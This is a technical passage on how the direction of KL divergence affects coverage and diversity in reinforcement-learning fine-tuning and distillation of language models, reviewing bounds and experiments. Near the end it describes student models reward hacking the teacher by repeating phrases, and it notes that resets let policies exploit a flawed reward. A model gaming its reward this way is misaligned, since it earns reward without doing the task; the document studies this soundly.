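where $q$ is the reference model's chance of a correct answer. This is always within a factor of two of the smaller of $1/q$ and $e^{1/\beta}$. If $q$ is one in a million and $\beta = 0.001$, the coefficient is a million, the same as the cost of sampling until a correct answer appears. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is only about 21,600, because the stronger penalty makes the target less ambitious: even a perfectly trained policy would be right only 2% of the time.

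For any algorithm in their framework, Foster and colleagues give the lower bound

$$\text{samples needed} \;\gtrsim\; \min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the maximum reward. This is their informal version. The formal theorem takes $R_{\max} = 1$ and has $e^{1/(2\beta)}$ in place of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is a much smaller number when $\beta$ is small but still an enormous one. The only way around the bound is to look up the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text.

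The framework gives each response a fixed list of numerical features, and the algorithm learns one weight per feature. This resembles training only the last layer of a neural network. The algorithm may sample from the policy at any setting of the weights, but it learns a response's features only by sampling that response. The proof uses a case with a single good response, hidden from the algorithm. A policy produces this response often only if its weights point in almost exactly the right direction. The algorithm can either search through directions, in which case the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of features, or sample from the reference model until the response appears.

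The bound counts samples, not reward evaluations, which may take far more time or money if they come from human experts or a slow proof checker. Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm draws many responses from the reference model but evaluates rewards only when the features of two responses differ in a way it has not yet explored. It still needs roughly $C_{\text{cov}}$ samples, multiplied by other factors, but the number of reward evaluations doesn't depend on coverage.

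The result also treats a response as a single unit. Suppose the target is twice as likely as the reference model to make the right choice at each of 100 steps. The coefficient is only 2 for each step, but $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, for the whole response. Foster and colleagues show that if the target has a suitable form at every step, the computation an algorithm needs can depend on the coefficient for a single step, provided the algorithm can restart from partial responses.

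The theorem also doesn't cover information from outside the model. A human or a stronger model can write down the hidden response, and SFT can then raise its probability. The bound is for the worst case, so a reward that gives partial credit may lead the policy to a good answer much sooner.

### Rewards that barely vary

Ordinary RL has a related difficulty even when it knows the exact average gradient. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient of the average reward on a prompt satisfies

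$$\|\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how much the model's logits change when its parameters change, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses. When $\sigma$ is close to zero, so is the gradient, even if the rewards are very low. With rewards of 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is small both when the policy nearly always fails and when it nearly always succeeds.

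The factor $L$ makes the bound loose for long responses, so the experiments are more informative than the inequality. Razin and colleagues examined seven text-generation datasets with GPT-2 and T5-base, two small models from 2019. Three of the datasets had many prompts on which the model's rewards were low and hardly varied. RL produced little improvement on those prompts, and it fell further behind SFT on datasets where such prompts were more common. RL was still extremely slow in controlled experiments designed to rule out poor exploration as the cause.

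Adam doesn't solve this problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts whose rewards vary still dominate the update. Razin and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate, a different sampling temperature and an entropy bonus were inadequate.

A short phase of SFT before RL worked best. The gradient of forward KL remains large when the policy rarely produces a target response, so a few steps can make that response likely enough for RL to reinforce. On some datasets, after SFT on only 1% of the prompts, RL reached 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. The SFT phase only had to produce enough variation in reward for RL to continue, so it didn't have to teach the whole task.

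### Experiments on one sentence and one mathematics problem

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied coverage directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained models to produce one exact sentence, a film quotation about a box of chocolates. This let them measure the probability of success before and after RL, using 10,000 samples each time.

With a *sparse* reward, the policy scored nothing unless its response contained the whole sentence. With a *dense* reward, it scored higher the fewer single-character edits were needed to turn its response into the sentence. The table shows results for models with no extra training on the sentence.

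| Model | Before RL | After RL with sparse reward | After RL with dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

When the model started from 3.5%, the reward stayed low for about 40 steps and then rose quickly. Clay and colleagues write that the model starting from about 0.5% "failed entirely" with the sparse reward, and its reward curve was flat during training. But its final measurement of 10.0% is about twenty times the starting value, so "very slow learning" would be a more accurate description. The model could also find the sentence by chance, since at a probability of 0.48%, about a quarter of batches of 64 samples would contain it at least once, compared with 90% of batches at 3.52%.

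The models in the table differ in size and training as well as in coverage. A better test is to change the coverage of one model. Clay and colleagues did this by running SFT on a mixture of the target sentence and other film quotations. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's starting probability from 0.48% to 14%, and RL with the sparse reward then reached 98.7%. They also trained copies of each model to avoid the sentence, and none of these copies produced it before or after RL.

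The dense reward helped the two small models, whose coverage was poor but not zero. It did not help Qwen3-8B or the models trained to avoid the sentence. The copy of Qwen3-1.7B trained with SFT on the sentence produced fewer exact matches with the dense reward than with the sparse one, probably because the dense reward also rewards near misses.

For the mathematical task, Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the 2025 AIME, an American competition. The problem was to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$, and the answer is 117. For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter model checked each attempt for five milestones, such as finding the relationship between $x$ and $y$. The milestones were worth 0.6 in total, with the later ones worth more, and a correct final answer scored 1. They measured the trained model's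 accuracy over 128 samples.

| Starting model | Before RL | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| After SFT on a correct solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| After training to avoid the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A starting probability of 3.9% was too low here, although 3.5% had been plenty for the film quotation. There is therefore no universal threshold above which sparse rewards work, because the number of samples, the length of training and the task also matter.

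The dense reward helped the unmodified model greatly, and some of the model's solutions combined steps differently from the solution used for SFT. But Clay and colleagues wrote this reward for one problem whose answer they knew. For example, they gave a score of 0.6 to the answer 118, which results from counting the pair (0, 0) twice. A reward like this contains much of the solution. The experiment therefore shows that good partial credit can make up for poor coverage, but not that developers can easily supply such credit for problems nobody has solved.

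### How training can lose good coverage

In those experiments, RL failed when coverage was poor from the start. Huang and colleagues proved that REINFORCE can also start with good coverage and destroy it. For every $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt and rewards no higher than 1, on which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. REINFORCE must eventually bring its average reward to within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible and keep it there. Before it does so, $C_\pi$ rises to

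$$C_\pi = e^{\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The number of training steps grows at least in proportion to this peak. Best-of-N would find the best response on the same problem with a handful of samples.

The theorem assumes exact gradients and a separate logit for each response, so neither sampling noise nor shared parameters can be the cause. It holds for any learning rate up to 0.2, with or without a KL penalty to the base model.

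Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 20%. A decent response has a reward of 0.95 and a probability of 40%, and ten bad responses with a reward of zero share the remaining 40%. The average reward is then 0.58. The exact gradient changes each logit at a rate equal to the response's probability multiplied by its reward minus the average reward. For the best response this is 0.2 × 0.42, or 0.084. For the decent one it is 0.4 × 0.37, or 0.148. Both logits rise, but the decent response's rises faster because the policy produces it more often.

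With small steps and no KL penalty, the equations give the following path, where training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Training time | Best response | Decent response | Bad responses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.58 |
| 110 | 3% | 96% | 1% | 0.94 |
| 1,900 | 0.7% | 99% | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| 5,100 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.97 |

The average reward never falls. Most of the early gain comes from producing the bad responses less often, and nearly all of their probability goes to the decent response. By the time the policy has only the best response's small advantage left to learn, it produces that response so rarely that the gradient on the response's logit is about 250 times smaller than at the start. Raising the best response's probability to 50% takes about 45 times as long as reaching an average reward of 0.94. If the decent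 response had a reward of 0.99 instead of 0.95, the best response's probability would fall to about one in 60 million before recovering.

In a real run, researchers would see the reward level off at 0.95 and probably stop training. When the probability of the best response was at its lowest, 0.7%, only about 36% of batches of 64 responses would contain it, and noise would make the recovery even less reliable.

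A KL penalty to the base model gives little protection here, even though the base model gives the best response 20% of the time. The penalty has to be weak, because a strong one would leave the tilted target itself with too little probability on the best response. In this example, the target gives that response 95% of the probability only if $\beta$ is below about 0.014. So weak a penalty has a noticeable effect only after the policy has moved far from the base model. The penalty is also a reverse KL, so its gradient on a response's logit is multiplied by the policy's probability for that response. At the low point in the table, a penalty with $\beta = 0.01$ would nearly double the gradient on the best response's logit, but that gradient would still be tiny.

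This failure depends on graded rewards. If every response scores 0 or 1, the average reward on a prompt is the chance of a correct answer, so one can't rise while the other falls. Across many prompts, a policy could still improve on some and get worse on others. The theorem is therefore most relevant to learned reward models and partial credit, including the kind Clay and colleagues used. Their model trained to avoid the correct solution reached an average reward of about 0.6, the most it could earn without a correct answer, and stayed there. It had no measurable coverage to lose, so this is not an example of the collapse, but it shows that training can stall at a policy that earns only partial credit.

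The theorem proves that bad cases exist, not that they are common. Huang and colleagues expect the effect to persist in practice because their construction is so simple, but they demonstrate it only in a small simulation, not in a language model. The separate logits are also an idealisation, because in a real model, learning to write the decent response might make a similar but better one more likely.

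### Resetting the reference model

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to use a strong penalty but to keep moving the model it refers to. Their scheme, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent, repeats two steps:

1. Make the current policy the new reference model.
2. Train towards the tilted target for that reference, with a penalty strong enough to keep the target close by.

Each round makes only a modest improvement, but the improvements accumulate. If every round reached its target exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds would be

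$$\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the tilted target for the original base model with $\beta$ divided by $t$. Fifty rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ therefore reach the same distribution as a single run at $\beta = 0.01$, but more safely. In the example above, the probability of the best response would rise from 20% to 32% after one round, 58% after ten and 99% after fifty. It could never fall, because each round multiplies it by a larger factor than the probability of any other response.

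Real training only approximates each target. Huang and colleagues show that if every round comes close enough, then on most prompts the policy's chance of producing a best response never falls below half the base model's. For a base model that finds the best response one time in six, with $\beta = 1$ and a final reward within 0.01 of the maximum, their proof requires 249 rounds, each ending with a reverse KL of about $6 \times 10^{-9}$ or less from its target. That accuracy is sufficient, but probably much stricter than necessary. They also derive versions of PPO and GRPO that achieve it with a number of samples and steps that grows polynomially, but only for policies with fixed features like those of Foster and colleagues.

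Developers were already using resets before this theory appeared. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL, a method for long RL runs, among the systems that periodically replace the reference model. ProRL's developers did so because the penalty for diverging from a fixed reference could dominate the loss and slow learning. The moving-average reference of Zhang and Ba is a gradual version of the same idea. But such systems often take only one to four gradient steps before collecting new samples, whereas the theory suggests solving each round's optimisation problem much more thoroughly.

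Resets also make the penalty less effective at its original purpose, keeping the policy near a model that writes sensible text. After many rounds, nothing keeps the policy near that model, so if the reward has a flaw, the policy can move towards exploiting it as freely as one trained with a very small $\beta$.

### How pre-training supplies coverage

All of this leaves the question of why a base model should ever produce correct answers to hard problems. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, trace it to the pre-training loss. They describe a model's coverage of its training data by the share of the data that the model makes much too rare:

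$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim p}\left[\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} \ge N\right]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution the training data came from. If $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is 0.02, then 2% of samples from $p$ are at least 100 times less likely under the model than under $p$. A lower value is better. Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N can match a policy that does the task well, using about $N$ samples, if and only if the value measured against that policy is low.

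Forward KL is the average of $\log(p(y)/\pi(y))$ over samples from $p$, and $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the chance that this same quantity exceeds $\log N$. A small average leaves little room for large values, which gives the bound

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)}{\log N - 1}$$

for $N$ greater than $e$. With a forward KL of 1, at most 17% of the data can be 1,000 times too rare. Reverse KL offers no such guarantee. A policy that drops a mode with 10% of the target's probability has a reverse KL of only 0.11, yet its $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at least 10% however large $N$ is. The mass-covering direction is therefore the right one for a stage of training whose job is to prepare a model for later sampling.

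On its own, though, the bound is too weak to explain why pre-training works. KL adds up over tokens, so an error of 0.01 per token becomes 10 over a response of 1,000 tokens. $N$ would then have to be about $10^{44}$ to bring the bound down to 10%. Chen and colleagues' main result is that models trained on the usual next-token loss can have much better coverage than you would expect from their KL.

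Forward KL can be infinite even when a model covers almost all of the data distribution. Suppose one of two possible responses has a probability of 0.001 in the data distribution, and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the rare response never appears. If it doesn't, the best fit gives it a probability of zero, which makes the forward KL infinite, although the model fails to cover only 0.1% of the distribution. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough data, coverage improves faster than KL does and doesn't get worse merely because responses are longer. The proof assumes that the model can represent the data distribution.

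Chen and colleagues tested this by training small models to find paths in graphs. As the paths got longer, the final forward KL rose in proportion, while coverage stayed about the same. During training, KL kept improving even when coverage got worse, and for large $N$ coverage was the better predictor of pass@N. The checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore not be the best one for RL. They propose comparing checkpoints in a tournament designed to measure coverage, and selecting checkpoints this way gave better models in this task.

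They prove their link to downstream performance for best-of-N, but not for RL. They say the need for coverage in methods such as GRPO is less well understood. A lower bound by Foster and colleagues supports the idea that RL needs good coverage, but a theorem by Huang and colleagues shows that good coverage at the start isn't always enough.

Pre-training can cover only what its data contains. If samples from the data distribution would solve a problem 10% of the time, a model that covers the data well will solve it reasonably often. If the data contains nothing like a solution, fitting it perfectly won't help, and the correct answers must come from elsewhere, such as SFT on solutions written by people or a stronger model.

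## Does changing the divergence restore diversity?

If reverse KL makes models lose diversity, training with another divergence should preserve it. Several groups have tried this since 2025. Some replaced the KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model, which also changes the target distribution. Others kept the target and replaced the divergence between the policy and the target.

The three explanations of diversity collapse lead to different predictions. The table lists these predictions for tasks with a verifier, where every correct answer has the same reward.

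| Suspected cause | Same target, divergence closer to forward KL | Forward-KL penalty | Extra samples from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | More diversity | More diversity | No effect on their own |
| Narrow target | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Sampling from the policy | Little effect | Little effect | More diversity |

The second row follows from the earlier result that both penalties preserve the reference model's probability ratios between equally rewarded answers. If the target is the problem, the remedy is to change the reward, as MARA does.

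### Forward KL without samples from the target

To estimate the forward-KL gradient without samples from the target, a trainer can sample from some other distribution $\mu$ and reweight:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{p(y)}{\mu(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

If $\mu$ is the reference model and the target is its distribution with all wrong answers removed, this is the same as rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A proof method that makes up 1% of the correct samples keeps appearing at that rate, even if the policy has stopped using it. However, the samples never improve, so hard problems continue to need many samples for each correct answer.

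If $\mu$ is the current policy, the samples improve as training goes on, but correct answers that have become rare get enormous weights. Kruszewski and colleagues found training unstable with divergences close to forward KL unless they capped $p(y)/\pi(y) - 1$ at 10. With this cap, an answer that is 500 times too rare gets a value of 10 instead of 499, so it receives only about 2% of the intended update.

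A forward-KL *penalty* is easier because its target is the reference model itself. The trainer can store some of the reference model's responses before RL begins and keep raising their probability during training.

Another approach uses a loss whose minimum is at the target, whichever policy supplied the samples. One such loss is *trajectory balance*, which comes from work on GFlowNets, models that learn to produce outcomes in proportion to a reward. Up to scale, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}u^2$, where $u(y) = \log\pi(y) - \log p(y)$ and $p$ is the target, with a learned estimate of its normalising constant. This is the k2 formula with the target in place of the reference model, so on the policy's own samples it gives the reverse-KL gradient.

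FlowRL applies GFlowNet ideas to language models. It learns the normalising constant and trains towards a target that gives every high-reward response some probability. However, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that FlowRL still minimises reverse KL.

Changing the loss to the k3 formula, $u + e^{-u} - 1$, gives the forward-KL gradient instead. The f-Trajectory Balance family of losses extends this idea to other f-divergences, so a trainer can change the direction of the KL by changing one function.

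### Keeping the target and changing the divergence

Kruszewski and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a seven-billion-parameter model, to write proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs automatically, using 10,000 training problems and 200 test problems. The target was always the starting model's distribution with wrong proofs removed, and the samples always came from the policy. Only the divergence changed, through a parameter $\alpha$ that runs from forward KL at 0 towards reverse KL at 1.

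In effect, each response received the reward

$$\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1$$

subject to the cap of 10. The table shows what this gives for different responses.

| Response | α = 0.999 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct, ten times too common | −0.002 | −0.68 | −0.82 | −0.90 |
| Correct, as common as in the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
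| Correct, ten times too rare | 0.002 | 2.16 | 4.62 | 9.00 |

At low $\alpha$, a correct proof gets a large bonus when the policy produces it too rarely. At $\alpha = 0.999$, all correct proofs get practically the same reward, so training is almost identical to ordinary RL without a KL penalty, as Kruszewski and colleagues note. They could not have used exact reverse KL, because it is infinite for this target whenever the policy can make a mistake.

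They compared each trained model's success rate on every test problem with the starting model's. They called a problem "lost" if the starting model solved it at least once and the trained model never did, and "newly easy" if its success rate rose to at least 80%.

| Training | Lost | Gained | Newly easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 24 | 3 | 81 |
| α = 0.999 | 16 | 6 | 68 |
| α = 0.25 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
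| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 34 |

With a divergence closer to forward KL, the model could still solve most of the problems it would otherwise have lost, but far fewer problems became easy. The same trade-off appeared in pass@k. GRPO without a penalty had a much higher pass@1 than the starting model, but the starting model was ahead by pass@16. Training with $\alpha = 0.25$ gave the best pass@256 of all the methods. Models that used a wider range of known theorems in their proofs tended to have higher pass@256 and lower pass@1.

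In the last row of the table, ordinary GRPO with a fairly strong KL penalty lost as few problems as $\alpha = 0.25$ did and made slightly more problems easy, which is hard to explain if reverse KL is to blame. A broader target cannot explain this result either. For a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, the tilted target at $\beta = 0.1$ is still correct 99.6% of the time, and it has the same ratios between correct proofs as the filtered target. The stronger penalty probably helped by changing the path of training.

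*Beyond Mode Collapse* is a weaker test, although its argument uses the same contrast between forward and reverse KL. Its method, DMPO, adds to the GRPO loss a term that compares two distributions over each group of sampled responses. The first gives each response a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and the second is based on the policy's average log-probability per token. The term penalises the squared difference between them, which Li, Li and colleagues chose over forward KL because its gradient is more stable.

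Squared difference is symmetric, so it has no forward or reverse direction. It also does little to correct a policy that strongly favours one correct answer over another. If both answers have 100 tokens and the policy produces one 1,000 times as often as the other, dividing the log-probabilities by 100 makes the split look like 52 to 48.

DMPO gave better results than GRPO. Li, Li and colleagues tested it on hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, and scored each valid solution against one from a standard algorithm. On problems presented as images, average quality was 43.1% for DMPO, 38.4% for GRPO and 38.9% for FlowRL. On six mathematics benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy was 44.5% for DMPO, 42.5% for GRPO and 40.2% for FlowRL.

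These figures measure the quality of the answers rather than their diversity, and the DMPO model had lower entropy than the GRPO model. When Li, Li and colleagues removed the GRPO loss and trained with only the matching term, quality on the image problems was 38.5%, almost the same as for GRPO. The gain therefore came from combining the two losses, and there is little reason to credit forward KL.

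### Changing the penalty

Wang and colleagues' earlier method, f-DPO, replaces DPO's reverse-KL penalty with another f-divergence. It trains on preference pairs fixed in advance, so its results don't show what happens when a model trains on its own samples.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared reverse KL, forward KL and *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which averages the KL from each of two distributions to an equal mixture of both, in RL with verifiable rewards. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries using the Bird dataset, then tested it on Bird and a second dataset, Spider. The single answers in the table come from greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step.

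| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, single answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Forward-KL penalty | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| Jensen-Shannon penalty | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

On the training task, reverse and forward KL preserved pass@16 equally well. Forward KL did better only on Spider, where its pass@16 was about five percentage points higher. No penalty in the table restored the starting model's pass@16 on either dataset.

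Results on mathematics were similar. Before training on mathematics problems, the same Llama model had an average pass@k of 55.1% over seven benchmarks, where $k$ was 8, 16 or 64. Training lowered the average to 51.8% without a penalty, 49.6% with reverse KL and 54.4% with forward KL. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training raised it from 65.4% to 67.7% without a penalty, 68.0% with reverse KL and 70.4% with forward KL.

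Li, Zhou and colleagues measured variety directly. They built a model that answered database questions in five styles, trained it with RL, and sampled 32 answers to each question. Most answers ended up in one style with a reverse-KL penalty, whereas the model kept considerably more of the styles with forward KL. The reward depended only on whether the query was correct, so a narrow target is unlikely to have caused the collapse into one style.

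However, the two penalties also differed in the data they used. The reverse-KL penalty used new samples from the policy. For forward KL, Li, Zhou and colleagues first sampled eight answers to each training question. They set aside the questions that the model usually got right, at least six times out of eight for Llama, and stored a correct answer to each. During RL, the model kept training on these stored answers, with no penalty on the remaining questions. This amounts to SFT on the model's own earlier correct answers, and the paper compares it to experience replay, an older technique of mixing past data into RL.

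The reverse-KL baseline may not have followed a reverse-KL gradient. Adding GRPO's usual k3 estimate to the loss gives, on average, the gradient of forward KL, as explained earlier. If the baseline did this, the two methods differed mainly in where their samples came from. The same doubt applies to the GRPO run with $\beta = 0.1$ in the Lean experiment.

The amount of stored data also affected the results. When Li, Zhou and colleagues used every training question for both RL and the Jensen-Shannon penalty, pass@16 rose to 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, the best results of any trained model, but single-answer accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, slightly below GRPO's.

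One set of runs does separate the effect of the KL direction from the effect of the data, by using the same kind of stored answers with a series of divergences between reverse and forward KL.

| Penalty on stored answers | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Near reverse KL | 69.1% | 80.1% |
| Halfway | 69.8% | 82.5% |
| Near forward KL | 70.4% | 83.6% |
| Forward KL | 71.6% | 85.7% |

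Pass@16 rose steadily as the divergence moved towards forward KL, as one would expect if reverse KL caused the loss of diversity. The likely reason is that divergences closer to forward KL pull harder on a stored answer when that answer is becoming rare. When the policy gives an answer a tenth of its original probability, the gradient on its log-probability has size 1 under forward KL, 0.66 under a divergence near forward KL and 0.29 under one near reverse KL. Increasing the weight of the penalty also strengthens this pull. With Jensen-Shannon divergence, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.2 increased pass@16 on Bird from 68.1% to 72.4%.

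### Experiments in which reverse KL did better

Yao and colleagues found the opposite when they compared forward and reverse KL penalties in FRPO, their version of GRPO that counts the KL of later tokens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and measured pass@16 on six benchmarks. With the k3 estimator, reverse KL scored higher on five of them, including MATH500, a standard set of competition problems, where it scored 84.8% against 75.6%. Forward KL scored higher only on the 2025 AIME, with 18.9% against 11.8%.

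Reverse KL scored higher than forward KL even on pass@16, which variety improves only when it produces correct answers to problems the model would otherwise miss. The difference is therefore not simply that reverse KL favours accuracy and forward KL favours variety. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept the policy's entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

The source of the samples may also explain why Yao and colleagues' results differ from those of Li, Zhou and colleagues. Yao and colleagues estimated forward KL from the policy's samples, so their penalty was unlikely to restore an answer that the policy had almost stopped producing.

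The results are noisy as well. Subtracting a baseline from the k3 estimate should only reduce noise, but it lowered reverse KL's score on MATH500 from 84.8% to 68.3%. Forward KL with a baseline scored 75.2%. The published standard deviations come from resampling the answers of a trained model, so they don't include differences between training runs.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, also report an advantage for reverse KL, but in a different role. Their objective has two penalties. One keeps the policy near the initial model, and the other keeps each step small by holding the policy near its version before the current update. In one experiment, they switched only the second penalty from reverse to forward KL. They trained Qwen2-7B to give helpful answers, with three random seeds, and a larger model scored the results. The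 forward-KL version learned more steadily but ended with a lower reward. They think it limited exploration by keeping the policy too close to its previous version.

This experiment measured only reward, so it can't show which KL direction preserves more variety. The published formula for the forward-KL version also appears to be wrong, because it subtracts an estimate of forward KL from the reward and so leaves out the gradient of the estimate itself. If the previous policy gave two responses 50% each and the current one gives them 60% and 40%, the remaining term lowers the second response's probability further, whereas the correct forward-KL gradient would raise it.

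In another comparison in the same paper, however, forward KL did better. The main method, DAR, samples responses from the previous policy, weights them by reward and by how likely they were under the initial model, and runs SFT on them. This minimises forward KL to the target of the two-penalty objective. He and colleagues also optimised that objective with a policy gradient, which minimises reverse KL to the same target. The policy-gradient version became unstable and its reward collapsed, while DAR remained stable and reached a higher final reward. Part of the difference may come from DAR's cap on its weights, which the policy-gradient version lacked.

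The two results are compatible because the choice of penalty is separate from the choice of divergence used to fit the target. DAR, for example, uses reverse KL for both of its penalties and forward KL to fit the resulting target.

### Which prediction did best

For tasks with a verifier, the narrow-target explanation fit the results worst. Blaming reverse KL fit best in the Lean experiment, the only one that varied the divergence to the target and nothing else. That change reduced the number of lost problems from 16 to 3. The policy supplied the samples in both runs, so the drop is also larger than one would expect if sampling were the whole problem. But the experiment used one model and one set of theorems, and in effect it compared near-forward KL with ordinary RL without a penalty.

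The experiments with penalties are harder to interpret because most of them changed the samples as well as the direction of the KL. Forward KL worked well with stored answers from the reference model and poorly with samples from the policy, which is consistent with the sampling explanation. But the direction still made a difference when only stored answers were used.

A correct answer probably survives RL if it keeps appearing in the training samples and training raises its probability when it becomes rare. Forward KL strengthens this effect, but a stronger KL penalty can do much the same. Neither can restore an answer that has disappeared from the samples. Distillation is a cleaner test of the effect of KL direction, because the trainer knows the target's probabilities.

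### Searching for undesirable outputs

Covering many modes matters for safety when the modes are different ways a model can fail. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 responses. Ordinary RL rarely samples such an answer, so it has few opportunities to make it less likely. RePULSe, a 2025 training method, adds to RL a learned sampler that looks for undesirable outputs, then trains the policy to make them less likely.

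The search's target is much like the tilted target, but favours low reward. If the sampler drops a mode of this target, the policy keeps a fault that nobody has found. Suppose two kinds of dangerous answer each occur once in 100,000 responses. A sampler that finds only one kind has a reverse KL of just $\log 2$ from the target. Training can then remove that kind completely, but this only halves the total risk. Developers who checked the result with the same sampler would find no dangerous answers.

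Forward KL is infinite if the sampler gives zero probability to any kind of failure in the target. Its usual disadvantage is that it leads the sampler to put some probability on outputs outside the target, but this matters less here because a reward model can be used to filter out the harmless ones. The sampler must still produce each kind of failure at least occasionally before training can make it more common in the search.

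## Distillation: comparing the directions when the target's probabilities are known

In *distillation*, a *student* model learns to imitate a *teacher*, usually a larger or better-trained model. The student is the policy, and the teacher's distribution is the target. The trainer can sample responses from the teacher, which is impossible with RL's tilted target. The trainer can also compute the probability the teacher gives to any response, which is impossible with human-written examples in SFT. The trainer can therefore minimise either direction of KL towards the same target.

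Distillation also gives much more information per response. A verifier returns one number for a whole response, whereas a teacher gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. This removes much of the sampling noise that complicates comparisons in RL.

### How on-policy distillation works

The simplest form of distillation is SFT on responses that the teacher wrote. In *on-policy distillation* the student writes the responses instead:

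1. The student generates a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the same prompt and response and gives each token a probability, based on the text before it. This is cheap because the teacher doesn't generate anything.
3. Each token gets the score $\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, where $p$ is the teacher and $\pi$ the student. The score is positive if the token is more likely under the teacher.
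4. A policy-gradient update makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely.

Suppose that at some position the student gives "remain" a probability of 0.9 and "melt" 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The score is −1.50 if the student writes "remain" and 2.08 if it writes "melt". The average score, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −1.15, which is the negative of the reverse KL between the two next-token distributions.

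Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 report *On-Policy Distillation* shows the token scores for a student's mistaken solution. The problem is to find how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan, and the student does the arithmetic without accounting for melting. The tokens that begin the misguided steps get the lowest scores. The wrong final answer gets no penalty, because it is predictable from the reasoning before it.

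Scoring only the sampled token takes little compute but gives a noisy estimate of the KL. If the trainer has both models' full next-token distributions, it can compute the exact KL at each position by summing over the vocabulary. It can then use forward KL just as easily, even on text the student wrote.

### MiniLLM

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *MiniLLM*, made an early case for reverse KL in distilling language models. They argued that a small student can't represent everything a large teacher might write, so forward KL makes it put probability on text the teacher would hardly ever produce, like the broad Gaussian fitted to two peaks. They saw mode-seeking as an advantage because it lets the student leave out the teacher's rarer responses and concentrate on writing the common ones correctly.

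They started from REINFORCE, with the teacher's scores as rewards. They used the full gradient, which credits each token with its own score and the scores of all later tokens.

Training with this gradient alone went badly, and Gu and colleagues made three changes:

- **Variance.** An early error affects the scores of everything after it, which makes the gradient noisy. They separated the current token's score from the later ones and calculated its average exactly by summing over the vocabulary.
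- **Reward hacking.** Students, especially small ones, sometimes produced repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. A model that has just read the same phrase several times will usually predict it again. Gu and colleagues therefore sampled each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. To correct for this, they used only the current token's probability ratio, which is less noisy than the exact correction but biased.
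- **Length bias.** The scores are negative on average, so a longer response tends to have a lower total, and the student drifted towards empty responses. They divided the sum of the later scores by the number of later tokens.

The repeated phrases are a counterexample to the claim, in the later report by Thinking Machines Lab, that reverse KL is "unhackable" because a low KL always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. After three repetitions of a phrase, a teacher can assign high probability to a fourth.

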